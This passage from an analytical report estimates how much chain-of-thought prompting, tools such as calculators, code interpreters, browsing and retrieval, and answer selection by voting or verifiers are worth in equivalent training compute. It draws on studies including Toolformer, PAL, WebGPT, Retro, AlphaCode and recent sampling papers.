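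Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. The gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on the MATH benchmark, but there was little or no difference on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, which mixes subjects, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. Most MMLU questions involve no calculation, which helps to explain why MMLU has the lowest usable CEG in the table above.

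"To CoT or not to CoT?" attributes much of the gain on mathematics and formal logic to carrying out the steps of a solution rather than planning them. Written steps give the model intermediate values to work from, whereas a model that answers directly has to produce the result at once. Questions about common knowledge involve few such values.

In these experiments the researchers told the models either to reason or to answer immediately. The difference in their results measures how much the reasoning helps, but not how much a user gains by asking for it, because many models already reason step by step when given a mathematics problem.

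### Models that already write out their steps

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the prompt adds when the model is free to reason without it. They gave three models the roughly 1,300 test problems of GSM8K, both with the question alone and with "Let's think step by step" added at the start of the model's reply. They also tried 1 to 16 worked examples chosen at random from the benchmark's training problems, averaging over ten runs.

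| Model | Question alone | With the phrase | Best score with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The step-by-step phrase added only 2.3 points each to Mathstral, which specialises in mathematics, and Qwen2.5, a general model with reported improvements in reasoning. That is about 30 more correct answers out of 1,300, and chance could account for a good part of the gain in either model. Repeating the runs would not show how much was chance, because the models always chose the most likely next token and would give the same answers to the same prompt. The phrase added 14.1 points to Llama, a general model that does not specialise in mathematics and sometimes stated an answer before working it out. The paper covers only one model size from each family, so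 these gains cannot be converted into compute.

The PaLM estimates come from prompts with worked examples, but such examples lowered the scores of Mathstral and Qwen2.5. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples distract a capable model by making it copy an unfamiliar style and format. The size of Qwen2.5's drop is uncertain because their text gives its best score with examples as 83.4%, while their results table includes an 87.6%. Part of the drop also came from how they read the answers. With one example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the benchmark's own format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state its final number.

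The choice of baseline can therefore make a technique look more useful than it is. Developers still commonly report new models' scores with worked examples in the prompt. A technique that raised Mathstral's score to 84% would seem to add about 10 points compared with its best score using examples, but the model already scores 83.8% when given only the question.

All three models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model in the current sense, trained by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested the opposite prompt on reasoning models, telling them to skip the long preliminary reasoning and go straight to a solution. Researchers measured the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. As the number of attempts grew, the models did as well as or better than they did with full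 reasoning, while using far fewer tokens. With similar token budgets, skipping the reasoning gave better results for most numbers of attempts.

Reasoning models may still need some working, since a written solution can contain steps of its own. The advantage also depended on having several attempts, so it is weak evidence about single answers. Still, the result suggests that a prompt that shortens a reasoning model's output can sometimes be more useful than one that asks for a longer one.

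## How much do calculators, code, search and retrieval add?

A model that writes out its reasoning must still do its own arithmetic and recall facts from its training, but a calculator or search engine can take over part of that work. Published compute-equivalent gains for tools range from 1 (no gain) on questions in foreign languages to more than 220 on a test of common misconceptions. Many of the larger figures come from comparisons between models from different families, or from tests where extra training compute hardly helps. The most solid estimates are for retrieval, in which software looks up similar text and feeds it to the model. By these estimates, retrieval improves prediction of ordinary web text about as much as multiplying training compute by roughly 10 to 20.

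### How a model calls a tool

A language model produces only text, so its request to a tool has to be text. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, give the example of a sentence reporting that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test. When the model reaches the percentage, it writes the calculator's name and the input "400 / 1400" between special markers. Software detects the marker that ends the request, pauses the model, runs the calculator and inserts the result, 0.29, into the text. The model then continues and writes "29%".

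The same procedure works for any tool whose input and output can be text, such as a search engine or a translation program. A base model hasn't learned when to call a tool or how to format the call. Developers can teach it by putting examples in the prompt or by fine-tuning it on texts that contain tool calls. People can write those texts, but Toolformer describes a way for the model to generate them itself.

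### Toolformer

The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of web pages. They gave it five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a program that translates into English, and a system that answers factual questions. For each tool they went through four steps:

1. They showed GPT-J a few examples of calls to the tool and had it insert similar calls into passages from the web pages.
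2. They ran every call and recorded the result.
3. They checked whether the result helped GPT-J predict the words that came next, and deleted the calls that didn't help enough.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-J on the passages with the surviving calls in place.

The check in step 3 compares two losses. L⁺ is GPT-J's loss on the next few tokens when it sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its losses with no call at all and with the call but no result. The researchers kept a call only if

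L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold they chose for each tool. Taking the lower of the two losses means the result itself has to help, since a well-phrased question can already hint at the answer. In a passage giving the length of the Nile, asking the question-answering system for that length reduced the loss by 2.08. In a passage about 85 patients, or 23% of a group, GPT-J asked the calculator for 85 / 23. The answer, 3.70, was useless and slightly raised the loss.

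Useful calls to some tools were rare. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand good examples for the calculator.

The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct answers. None of the models saw solved examples. "Tools off" is the fine-tuned model with tool calls blocked.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | OPT-66B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
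| SQuAD (completing factual statements) | 17.8 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 21.6 | 26.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| MLQA, questions in Spanish | 15.2 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| MLQA, questions in German | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

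Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-J took 1.5e22 FLOP to train and GPT-3 took about 3.1e23, about 20 times as much. Toolformer scored higher than GPT-3 on facts, arithmetic and dates, so they put its CEG on those tasks at more than 20. It scored below GPT-3 on question answering but above OPT-66B, Meta's 66-billion-parameter model. Meta trained OPT-66B for 140,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is about 1.1e23 FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule and implies a CEG of more than 7. Davidson and colleagues found no significant improvement on the multilingual questions.

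The bound of 7 is very weak evidence of how much search adds, because GPT-J, OPT and GPT-3 come from three developers who used different training data, so their scores don't lie on one curve. On Natural Questions, plain GPT-J scored 12.8% and OPT-66B scored 11.4%. The rule that produced the bound would therefore make plain GPT-J worth more than seven times its own training compute. On the other two question-answering sets, plain GPT-J came within two points of OPT-66B.

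GPT-3 is a better reference point here because it clearly outscored plain GPT-J on all three sets. Reading compute from score on a straight line between those two models, as in the first section, gives Toolformer a CEG of about 9 on WebQuestions, 5 on Natural Questions and 2 on TriviaQA. These estimates still mix two model families, but they suggest that a simple search engine was worth a single-digit multiple of compute. Schick and colleagues attribute the limited gain to the engine, which often returned irrelevant pages, and to Toolformer's inability to rephrase a query that had failed.

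The bound of 20 has different weaknesses on each type of task. For factual statements, Toolformer called its question-answering system, Atlas, 98.1% of the time. Atlas is itself a language model with access to retrieved text, and other researchers had already tuned it to answer factual questions. The CEG counts GPT-J's training compute but not the compute that went into Atlas, so it leaves out some of the compute behind the gain.

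Most of the gain on arithmetic came from the calculator, which at least doubled scores on all three sets when enabled. But fine-tuning alone lifted GPT-J above GPT-3 on ASDiv (14.8% versus 14.0%), so it is enough to support a bound of 20 on that set.

The ratio has no meaning for Dateset, which asks questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, because a model can't learn today's date from any amount of pretraining. Scores without tools even fall as the models get larger. On the other set of time-related questions, which covers facts that change over the years, Toolformer beat GPT-3 by only 0.8 points and used the calendar on 0.2% of the questions.

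The translation tool helped a little in all six languages. The result looks like a failure of the tool because fine-tuning on web pages had lowered GPT-J's scores in several of them, including German, and the translator didn't make up the loss. GPT-3 did far worse than GPT-J in most of these languages, mainly because it often failed to answer in English as instructed. If Davidson and colleagues had compared Toolformer with GPT-3 here too, they would have obtained an estimate of more than 20 for Spanish and German.

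The gains also depended on model size. Schick and colleagues applied the method to four smaller models from the GPT-2 family. Those with fewer than about 775 million parameters did no better with tools than without, except when using the search engine.

### Letting a program do the calculation

A calculator does one calculation at a time, and the model still has to keep track of the solution. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) moves more of the work to a Python interpreter. The prompt contains solved examples in which the working is a short Python program. Asked how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the model writes code that sets the starting money, the number of bagels and the price, then multiplies and subtracts. The interpreter runs the code to produce the answer.

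The test used OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on text and code, and compared this method with prompts whose examples gave only answers and prompts whose examples showed reasoning in words.

| Test | Answer only | Reasoning in words | Program and interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM-Hard (the same, with large numbers) | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
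| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 74.0 | 76.9 | 79.6 |
| Penguins (questions about a small table) | 71.1 | 79.2 | 93.3 |
| Object counting | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 |

The researchers made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The score for reasoning in words fell by about two thirds. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the model wrote almost the same reasoning for the large numbers as for the small ones, so it mostly knew the method but made arithmetic errors, which a code interpreter fixes.

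Writing programs didn't help Codex when it had to work out their results itself. Without an interpreter to run the code, it scored 23.2% on GSM8K in a test by Gao and colleagues, far below its score with reasoning in words. Earlier work gained 2.3 points on GSM8K by using a calculator to correct the arithmetic in Codex's written reasoning, compared with 6.4 points from running programs.

Gao and colleagues report that Codex beat Google's 540B PaLM by about 15 points on GSM8K when it solved the problems by writing programs. Codex already led by 8.7 points when both models reasoned in words, so programs added only 6.4. That gain fell to 2.4 points (80.4% versus 78.0%) when each method generated 40 answers and submitted the most common one.

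The model also has to be able to write working code. On GSM8K, text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI text model, did better reasoning in words than writing programs, while two later versions did better with programs. Like step-by-step prompting, this technique can have a CEG below 1 for a weak model and above 1 for a stronger one.

The 2023 review gives no CEG for program-aided reasoning. If GSM8K scores rise with compute as fast as Epoch AI's measured trend on MATH Level 5, which is 17 points per tenfold increase, then the 6.4-point gain is worth roughly 2.4 times the compute and the 38-point gain on GSM-Hard roughly 170 times. The second figure is so large mostly because GSM-Hard questions need the same reasoning as GSM8K's but have harder arithmetic.

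### Browsing the web

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) gave GPT-3 a much richer tool, a text-only web browser. At each step the model receives a written summary that includes the question and the text of the current page. It replies with one command: search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, or quote a passage. When the browsing ends, the model writes an answer from the saved quotations. The researchers taught it the commands by fine-tuning it on about 6,000 recordings of people using the same browser, mostly to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

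Two CEGs come from this work. The first, about 13, is based on the scores that a reward model, of the kind used to train InstructGPT, gave to the answers. Doubling the number of recordings raised the score by about 0.13, and doubling the number of parameters raised it by roughly 0.09. Eight times more recordings is three doublings, worth 0.39. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters is 3.75 doublings, worth about 0.34. Eight times more recordings therefore had a slightly larger effect than 13 times more compute.

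But every model in that comparison could already browse, so the figure of 13 measures the value of extra browsing practice, not what the browser adds to a model without one. It also sounds larger than it is, because with a lead of 0.39 points, people would prefer the better answer only about 60% of the time. Nakano and colleagues call the trend for parameters noisy, and using the two trends directly would give about 20 instead of 13.

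The second figure, more than 220, comes from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The smallest WebGPT, with 760 million parameters, beat the plain 175B GPT-3, which took roughly 220 times more compute. The WebGPT models also used best-of-n, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers, so browsing can't account for the whole gain. People preferred the 175B WebGPT's best answer out of 64 to its single answer 68% of the time, which gives an idea of how much selection matters.

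The bound also has the same weakness as InstructGPT's on this test. Plain GPT-3 didn't improve with size under either of the prompts the researchers used, so even a small gain from browsing could have produced the figure of 220. The researchers also scored GPT-3's answers with an automatic metric but had people grade WebGPT's, because the metric suited only answers written in GPT-3's style.

On TruthfulQA, the largest WebGPT model gave answers that were both true and informative 54% of the time. InstructGPT, which has no browser, reached 69% in OpenAI's later tests. The scoring may have differed slightly, but much of the improvement on this benchmark evidently doesn't depend on looking anything up.

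### Retrieval without a request

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that retrieves text automatically, without a request from the model. Software divides a very large body of text into chunks of 64 tokens and stores each one with the chunk that followed it. To index the chunks, it uses BERT to convert each one into a list of numbers, with similar chunks getting similar lists. As the model writes, the software finds the stored chunks closest to the last 64 tokens and feeds them, with their continuations, into extra layers of the model. If a stored passage resembles the text so far, its continuation is a good clue to what comes next. At test time the database held 1.75 trillion tokens.

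The researchers called the system Retro. They trained some models with retrieval from the start and added it to others after pretraining. Only the second approach counts as a post-training enhancement. For it, they froze the original parameters and trained only the new layers, using 3% as much text as pretraining had. These models performed nearly as well as those trained with retrieval throughout.

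All of the models trained on the same number of tokens, so compute is proportional to size. Davidson and colleagues compared them on four datasets:

- On C4, a large collection of web text, the 172M model with retrieval predicted text better than a plain 1.5B model, and the 425M model did better than a plain 7.5B one. The CEGs are 8 and 17.
- On Wikitext103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the 172M model with retrieval beat every plain model, which gives 43.
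- On Curation Corpus, a set of article summaries, and on LAMBADA, retrieval made almost no difference.

These figures appear to be slightly too low, because the sizes in the ratios match the models with their retrieval layers attached. Borgeaud and colleagues list the plain models, without those layers, as having 132 million, 368 million, 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Using the plain sizes throughout gives ratios of about 10 and 19 on C4 and 53 on Wikitext103.

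This is better evidence than the comparisons for Toolformer, because the enhanced and plain models have the same design, training set and token count. Borgeaud and colleagues also found that the benefit stayed about the same from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, and on some datasets matched that of a tenfold increase in model size. The benefit of step-by-step prompting, by contrast, grew with model size.

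The Wikitext103 figure still deserves little weight, because the database contained some of the test. The researchers had removed the test articles from their copy of Wikipedia, along with documents that closely resembled test documents, but some overlapping passages remained. In a separate experiment, they measured a smaller model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It was 22.96 without retrieval, 18.97 with Wikipedia as the database, and 3.92 with the full database. Copying must explain much of the drop from 18.97 to 3.92.

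C4 also overlaps with the database, but copying can't explain the whole gain there. Retrieval still helped on passages that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with the closest stored text. It also improved predictions on Wikipedia articles that people wrote or heavily edited after the researchers collected their data.

Retrieval helps when the database holds something relevant. Summaries in Curation Corpus draw only on the article given to the model, so there is little to look up. On the mathematics portion of the Pile, a mixed collection of texts, the 7.5-billion-parameter Retro did no better than its counterpart without retrieval, but on most other portions it beat models from other families with 178 billion and 280 billion parameters.

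All of these CEGs are for next-word prediction. Borgeaud and colleagues also tested question answering, using passages chosen by a separate search system. A plain 7B model answered 30.4% of Natural Questions correctly, and the 7.5B Retro, after fine-tuning for the task, answered 45.5%. They report no larger plain model on that test, so the 15-point gain can't be converted into a compute equivalent from their results.

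### Which pairs of scores convert into compute

Comparing the same model with and without a tool avoids mixing model families, but converting the difference into training compute still requires tool-free scores from models of other sizes in that family. Most of the pairs above lack those scores.

| Pair | Without | With | Can it be converted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with an interpreter, GSM8K | 65.6 | 72.0 | Only with a slope borrowed from another test |
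| Retro, Natural Questions | 30.4 | 45.5 | No, there is only one plain size |
| Toolformer with search, Natural Questions | 12.6 | 17.7 | Roughly, using a larger model from another family |
| Toolformer with a calendar, Dateset | 5.9 | 27.3 | No, a plain model can't know the date |

These experiments all date from 2021 to 2023, so they can't show how much a tool adds to a current model, which may already do the arithmetic correctly or know the fact. A developer's scores for a 2025 or 2026 model would need the same checks. For mathematics, converting a tool's gain into training compute makes sense in principle, because larger models without tools get better at calculation.

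Search has a compute equivalent when it finds obscure facts that were in the model's training data, since more pretraining can also teach those, but not when it finds facts that appeared after the data were collected. An exam such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions across many academic subjects, may mix calculation, lookup and reasoning, so a single pair of scores with and without tools wouldn't show which of these skills the tools had improved. If the model also took many steps with its tools, as an agent does, the difference between the scores would include the effect of the software that managed those steps.

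## Can generating many answers and picking the best replace a larger model?

A language model normally chooses each token partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly on a later attempt after getting it wrong on the first. A developer can therefore generate many answers and submit one. Davidson and colleagues estimate compute-equivalent gains from about 6 to more than 100 for such techniques, all in mathematics and programming, where software can check many answers automatically. Rough conversions of 2026 results give gains from about 20 on hard mathematics problems to below 1 on a set of science questions, where picking among several answers lowered the score.

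### Ways to pick an answer

Majority voting means generating many answers and submitting the most common one. If a model attempts a problem 40 times and gets 72 in 18 attempts, 68 in nine, and other numbers in the rest, the submitted answer is 72. The method needs no extra training, and Google used it with Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific text. But it requires software that can recognize when two answers are the same, which is hard for essays and programs, and it fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong.

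Best-of-n uses a second model to score each of n answers and submits the highest-scoring one. WebGPT did this with a reward model trained on human preferences. For questions with a right answer, the scoring model is usually a verifier, which estimates how likely an answer is to be correct. Developers can train a verifier on whether the final answer is right or whether each step is. If the answer is a program, they can also run it against tests.

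### Verifiers that judge the final answer

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K word problems. They trained a verifier on the 7,500 training problems in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the problems and their written solutions. This model is the generator.
2. They had the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer.
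3. They fine-tuned a second model of the same size on these 750,000 or so solutions to predict whether a solution is correct.

Training of the generator stopped after two passes through the data. With more training, its solutions became too alike, so fewer problems had a correct solution among the 100.

On each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one the verifier scored highest. The baseline, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for 20 passes over the training data, gave a single answer. Both systems could use a calculator, so the comparison doesn't include the calculator's benefit.

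With a verifier picking the best of 100 solutions, the 6.7B-parameter GPT-3 slightly outscored the fine-tuned 175B model. The larger model took about 26 times as much training compute, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is above 26. Generating and scoring 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as generating one.

The bound of 26 holds only for the full training set. With few training problems, a verifier was no better than fine-tuning, so its CEG was 1 or less. Cobbe and colleagues think that a verifier with little data memorises the right answers before it learns to recognise correct reasoning. The 175B verifiers needed fewer problems than the 6.7B ones to overtake their baselines.

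Scores on GSM8K also rose slowly with model size, which inflates any CEG measured on that benchmark. Cobbe and colleagues extended the trend for fine-tuned models and estimated that solving 80% of the problems would require 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 has.

The 6.7B system improved as it generated more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then got worse. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the top-ranked solutions improved the results further. It worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

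A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that verifiers may rely on fairly crude cues instead of checking each solution thoroughly.

### Verifiers that judge each step

Labels based on the final answer mark a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number through faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label individual steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, collecting 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH benchmark. A verifier trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct, and these probabilities are multiplied to score the whole solution. A ten-step solution with a probability of 95% at every step scores 0.95^10, or about 0.6.

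The study's largest models were fine-tuned from the base version of GPT-4. Choosing among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem, the step-level verifier picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. A verifier trained on final answers reached about 72%, slightly better than majority voting.

This wasn't a clean comparison because the two verifiers had trained on different solutions. One had trained on solutions labelled by people, most of them wrong but convincing, while the final-answer verifier had trained on a much larger random sample. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with smaller models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute, and trained both types of verifier on the same solutions.

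The 2023 review's CEG for step-level judging comes from this smaller experiment. With final-answer verifiers, the small system solved about 52% of the problems and the large one about 72%, so 200 times more compute was worth 20 points. Step-level judging added about 8 points to the small system. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

This is the gain over a final-answer verifier, not over a single answer. The line is based on two systems, and the larger one had both a better generator and a better verifier. On the same line, the 6-point gap between the two large verifiers corresponds to a CEG of about 5.

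A bigger weakness is that the labels in the small experiment came from the large step-level verifier, because paying people to label that many solutions would have cost too much. So a model with 200 times the pretraining compute helped produce the gain. A developer with only the small model would need human labels, and 800,000 of them would take more than 1,100 hours even at five seconds each.

Step-level judging also did better on unfamiliar questions. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams, the large step-level verifier got 72.9% right, the final-answer verifier 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The final-answer verifier's lead over voting came from the competition mathematics questions. Voting beat it on the other three subjects, including calculus, where voting got 80.0% right and the verifier 68.9%. A trained verifier therefore isn't always better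 than majority voting.

Later methods avoid most of the human labelling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, in which a model completes a partial solution many times. The label for the latest step is the fraction of completions that reach the known answer. This works only for problems whose final answer is already known.

### AlphaCode

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) sampled far more heavily, generating thousands of programs for each competitive programming problem. It discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement and submitted ten of the rest. A problem counted as solved if any of the ten was correct.

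DeepMind then added six techniques one at a time. The table shows the results with 1,000 samples per problem, as Davidson and colleagues compiled them.

| Model | Techniques in use | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | none | 6.7% |
| 1B | masked language modelling | 6.6% |
| 1B | + tempering | 7.7% |
| 1B | + tags and ratings | 6.8% |
| 1B | + value conditioning | 10.6% |
| 1B | + GOLD | 12.4% |
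| 1B | + clustering (all six) | 12.2% |
| 300M | all six | 7.5% |

The 300M model with all six techniques beat the 1B model with none. The larger model had 1.1 billion parameters and trained on 590 billion tokens, while the smaller had 284 million parameters and trained on 354 billion tokens, so the larger one used about 6.5 times as much training compute. The six techniques together therefore have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 6.

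The review lists this as a technique for choosing among solutions, but the first five techniques change how DeepMind fine-tuned the model. Value conditioning, which gave the biggest improvement, trains the model on both correct and incorrect programs, each labelled as correct or incorrect. Only clustering chooses among programs. A second model writes extra test inputs, software groups the programs that behave the same way on them, and the system submits one program from each of the ten largest groups. With 1,000 samples, clustering slightly lowered the score.

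The effect of taking more samples is clearer. With all six techniques, the 300M model with a million samples beat a 9B model with 1,000. The 9B model took about 108 times as much training compute, so taking 1,000 times as many samples gave a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 100. Each of the small model's programs took about 1/30 as much compute to generate, but it generated 1,000 times as many, so it used over 30 times as much compute per problem.

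Programming contests suit this approach unusually well, because example tests remove most of the bad programs and contestants get several submissions. The figure of 100 also isn't strictly a CEG, since neither model was compute-optimal. The usual rule is about 20 training tokens per parameter, but the 9B model had about 140 and the 300M model about 1,250. Training a small model for so long may still be a good choice if it will generate many answers.

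### Choosing a model's size with sampling in mind

Two studies from 2024, one by Charlie Snell and colleagues and the other by Bradley Brown and colleagues, compared small models that generated many answers with larger models that generated fewer. According to Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, both studies found that the small models could match or beat the large ones. Both studies used existing models, whereas Roberts and colleagues asked what model a developer should train if it knows in advance how much compute it will have for answering questions.

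Their measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If each answer to a problem is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is the average over its problems, so the formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its pass@k is 50% however many answers it gives. Putting the average of 50% into the formula with k = 5 would wrongly give 97%.

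Roberts and colleagues fitted the model's loss on the answers as a function of its parameters N, its training tokens D and the number of answers k:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

The first three terms are a standard formula for pretraining, and the researchers added the fourth for repeated sampling. They then searched for the best N, D and k while keeping training compute (6 × N × D) and compute per output token (2 × N × k) each within its own limit. Halving the model's size lets the developer double both the training tokens and the number of answers within the same limits.

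They also fitted a second formula, which predicts pass@k directly and allows for some problems being harder than others. The recommended models are far smaller under both formulas than under the 20-token rule, and are trained on far more tokens per parameter. They are smallest under the second formula.

To test the forecasts, Roberts and colleagues fitted the formulas to 85 existing models and trained 21 more with much higher ratios of tokens to parameters. The first formula predicted the new models' results with an average error of 2.8% and the second with 8.4%, though both were somewhat too optimistic. They then compared the best of the new models with those the standard approach would choose at the same training and inference budgets. The table shows pass@k on four public tests, with model sizes in brackets.

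| Test | Small, long-trained model | Standard choice |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| SciQ (science exams) | 1.2% (37M) | 0.22% (611M) |
| SciQ, after fine-tuning | 66.8% (84M) | 57.6% (347M) |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.4% (37M) | 0.30% (901M) |
| OpenBookQA, after fine-tuning | 2.6% (37M) | 0.38% (901M) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |
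| ARC-Easy, after fine-tuning | 8.2% (37M) | 3.4% (455M) |

The small models also outperformed the larger ones on four sets of synthetic questions. Within the inference budget, a 37M model could generate about 27 answers, a 455M model about two, and a 901M model only one.

The advantage survived fine-tuning, although the best models then had somewhat fewer training tokens per parameter. This agrees with earlier findings that models trained on very many tokens per parameter are harder to fine-tune. The researchers fine-tuned each model only modestly, with six passes over the training questions for one test, and did not try instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

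These experiments are convincing for very small models. All the models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, but the forecasts extend to training runs about 400,000 times larger than those in the table. To make small models cheap to run, developers already train them on more tokens per parameter than recommended. Meta trained Llama-2-7B on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter. The paper calls this 290 times the recommended ratio, but it is about 14 times.

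The CEG of repeated sampling is harder to define if the best model depends on how many answers it will give. The baseline is usually a curve through the models that perform best when giving a single answer. In that case, a developer planning to generate 30 answers per question would train a different model, and the measured gain depends on whether that model or the single-answer one generates the extra samples.

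The scores in the table also assume that someone can pick out the right answer. The researchers calculated them from the probability each model gave to the correct answer, so they did not need a verifier, and the inference budget does not include running one.

### When nothing can identify the right answer

Generating more answers makes it more likely that at least one is right, but doesn't show which one. For example, a program that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with four options has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight guesses, but a user who has to submit one of those guesses still has a 25% chance of being right.

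*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the benefit of multiple attempts a realistic selection method can recover. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repair tasks scored by hidden tests. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks in a single attempt. With eight attempts per task, at least one was correct on 79.0% of them. A language model without access to the hidden tests then rejected bad attempts and compared the rest in pairs. The attempts it picked solved 76.4% of the tasks, so selection recovered 78% of the possible gain.

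Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 4.5 also has a reported score of 76.4% at a similar cost per task. This suggests that sampling can replace a larger model on some work, but the two scores come from different developers and set-ups, so we can't calculate a CEG from them.

*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) reports similar tests with five answers per question from Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The table combines results from the two papers, and its last column shows the score with a perfect selector.

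| Test | How the answer was chosen | One answer | Chosen answer | Any answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | language model | 67.0 | 76.4 | 79.0 |
| MATH, levels 4 and 5 | language model | 48.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| miniF2F-hard (formal proofs) | language model | 19.5 | 25.0 | 32.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | tests in the problem | 72.3 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | language model | 72.3 | 75.8 | 84.1 |
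| LiveCodeBench | tests the model wrote | 72.3 | 75.0 | 84.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | language model | 47.6 | 46.0 | 50.7 |

The three LiveCodeBench rows use the same answers and differ only in how one is chosen. Tests supplied with the problem recovered more than two thirds of the possible gain, compared with less than a quarter for tests the model wrote itself. The model's own tests often failed correct programs, and in nearly two thirds of cases none of the five programs passed them, so the system used the first answer. The result for the supplied tests may be too high, because Hu did not fully check that they were separate from the tests used for scoring.

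On GPQA Diamond, the five answers were identical for 88% of the questions, so selection could affect only the remaining 12%. The language model that picked an answer corrected five wrong first answers but replaced 15 right ones with wrong ones. Majority voting lowered the score by the same amount. Based on Epoch AI's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a perfect selector would have been worth about 1.8 times the training compute, and the language model was worth about 0.7 times.

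Gains can be larger in mathematics. The 22-point gain that Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured on MATH converts to a CEG of about 20 using Epoch AI's slope for MATH Level 5, and a perfect selector would have given a CEG of about 35. Hu's best method on MATH, a form of majority voting that counts 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer, gained 6 points over a single answer, or a CEG of about 2. Using a language model to choose gave lower scores than ordinary majority voting. These conversions are rough because the slope comes from other models and a slightly different set of problems.

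Better information helps a selector more than additional votes do. In theory, even a weak judge can select reliably if it casts enough independent votes. If it prefers the better of two answers with probability 1/2 + σ, the majority of r independent votes is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). With σ = 0.09, about 185 votes would bring that below 5%. But votes from the same model are unlikely to be independent. For GPT-5.4 nano's attempts, one vote per pair gave 75.5%, three gave 76.2%, and further votes added little.

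When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave the judge access to the code repository in an experiment with another model's attempts, σ rose from 0.04 to 0.09 and the judge recovered 40% of the possible gain, up from 24%. The attempts were the same in both cases.

Choosing the best answer can't help if every answer is wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, going from eight attempts to 16 raised the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt only from 79.0% to 79.2%. Of the tasks that GPT-5.4 nano's system failed with eight attempts, 89% had no correct attempt.

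The gap is wider for open-ended work. *Reward Engine* (2026) tested selection on two benchmarks for agents that use tools. On WorkBuddy Bench Office, choosing by a reward score gave 82.2, always submitting the revised version gave 81.1, and a perfect choice would have given 87.5. On Claw-Eval, the corresponding scores were 91.5, 91.0 and 95.1. Neither improvement over the fixed rule was statistically significant, and the researchers did not test whether spending the same compute on more samples would have worked as well.

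## How much do agent scaffolds add?

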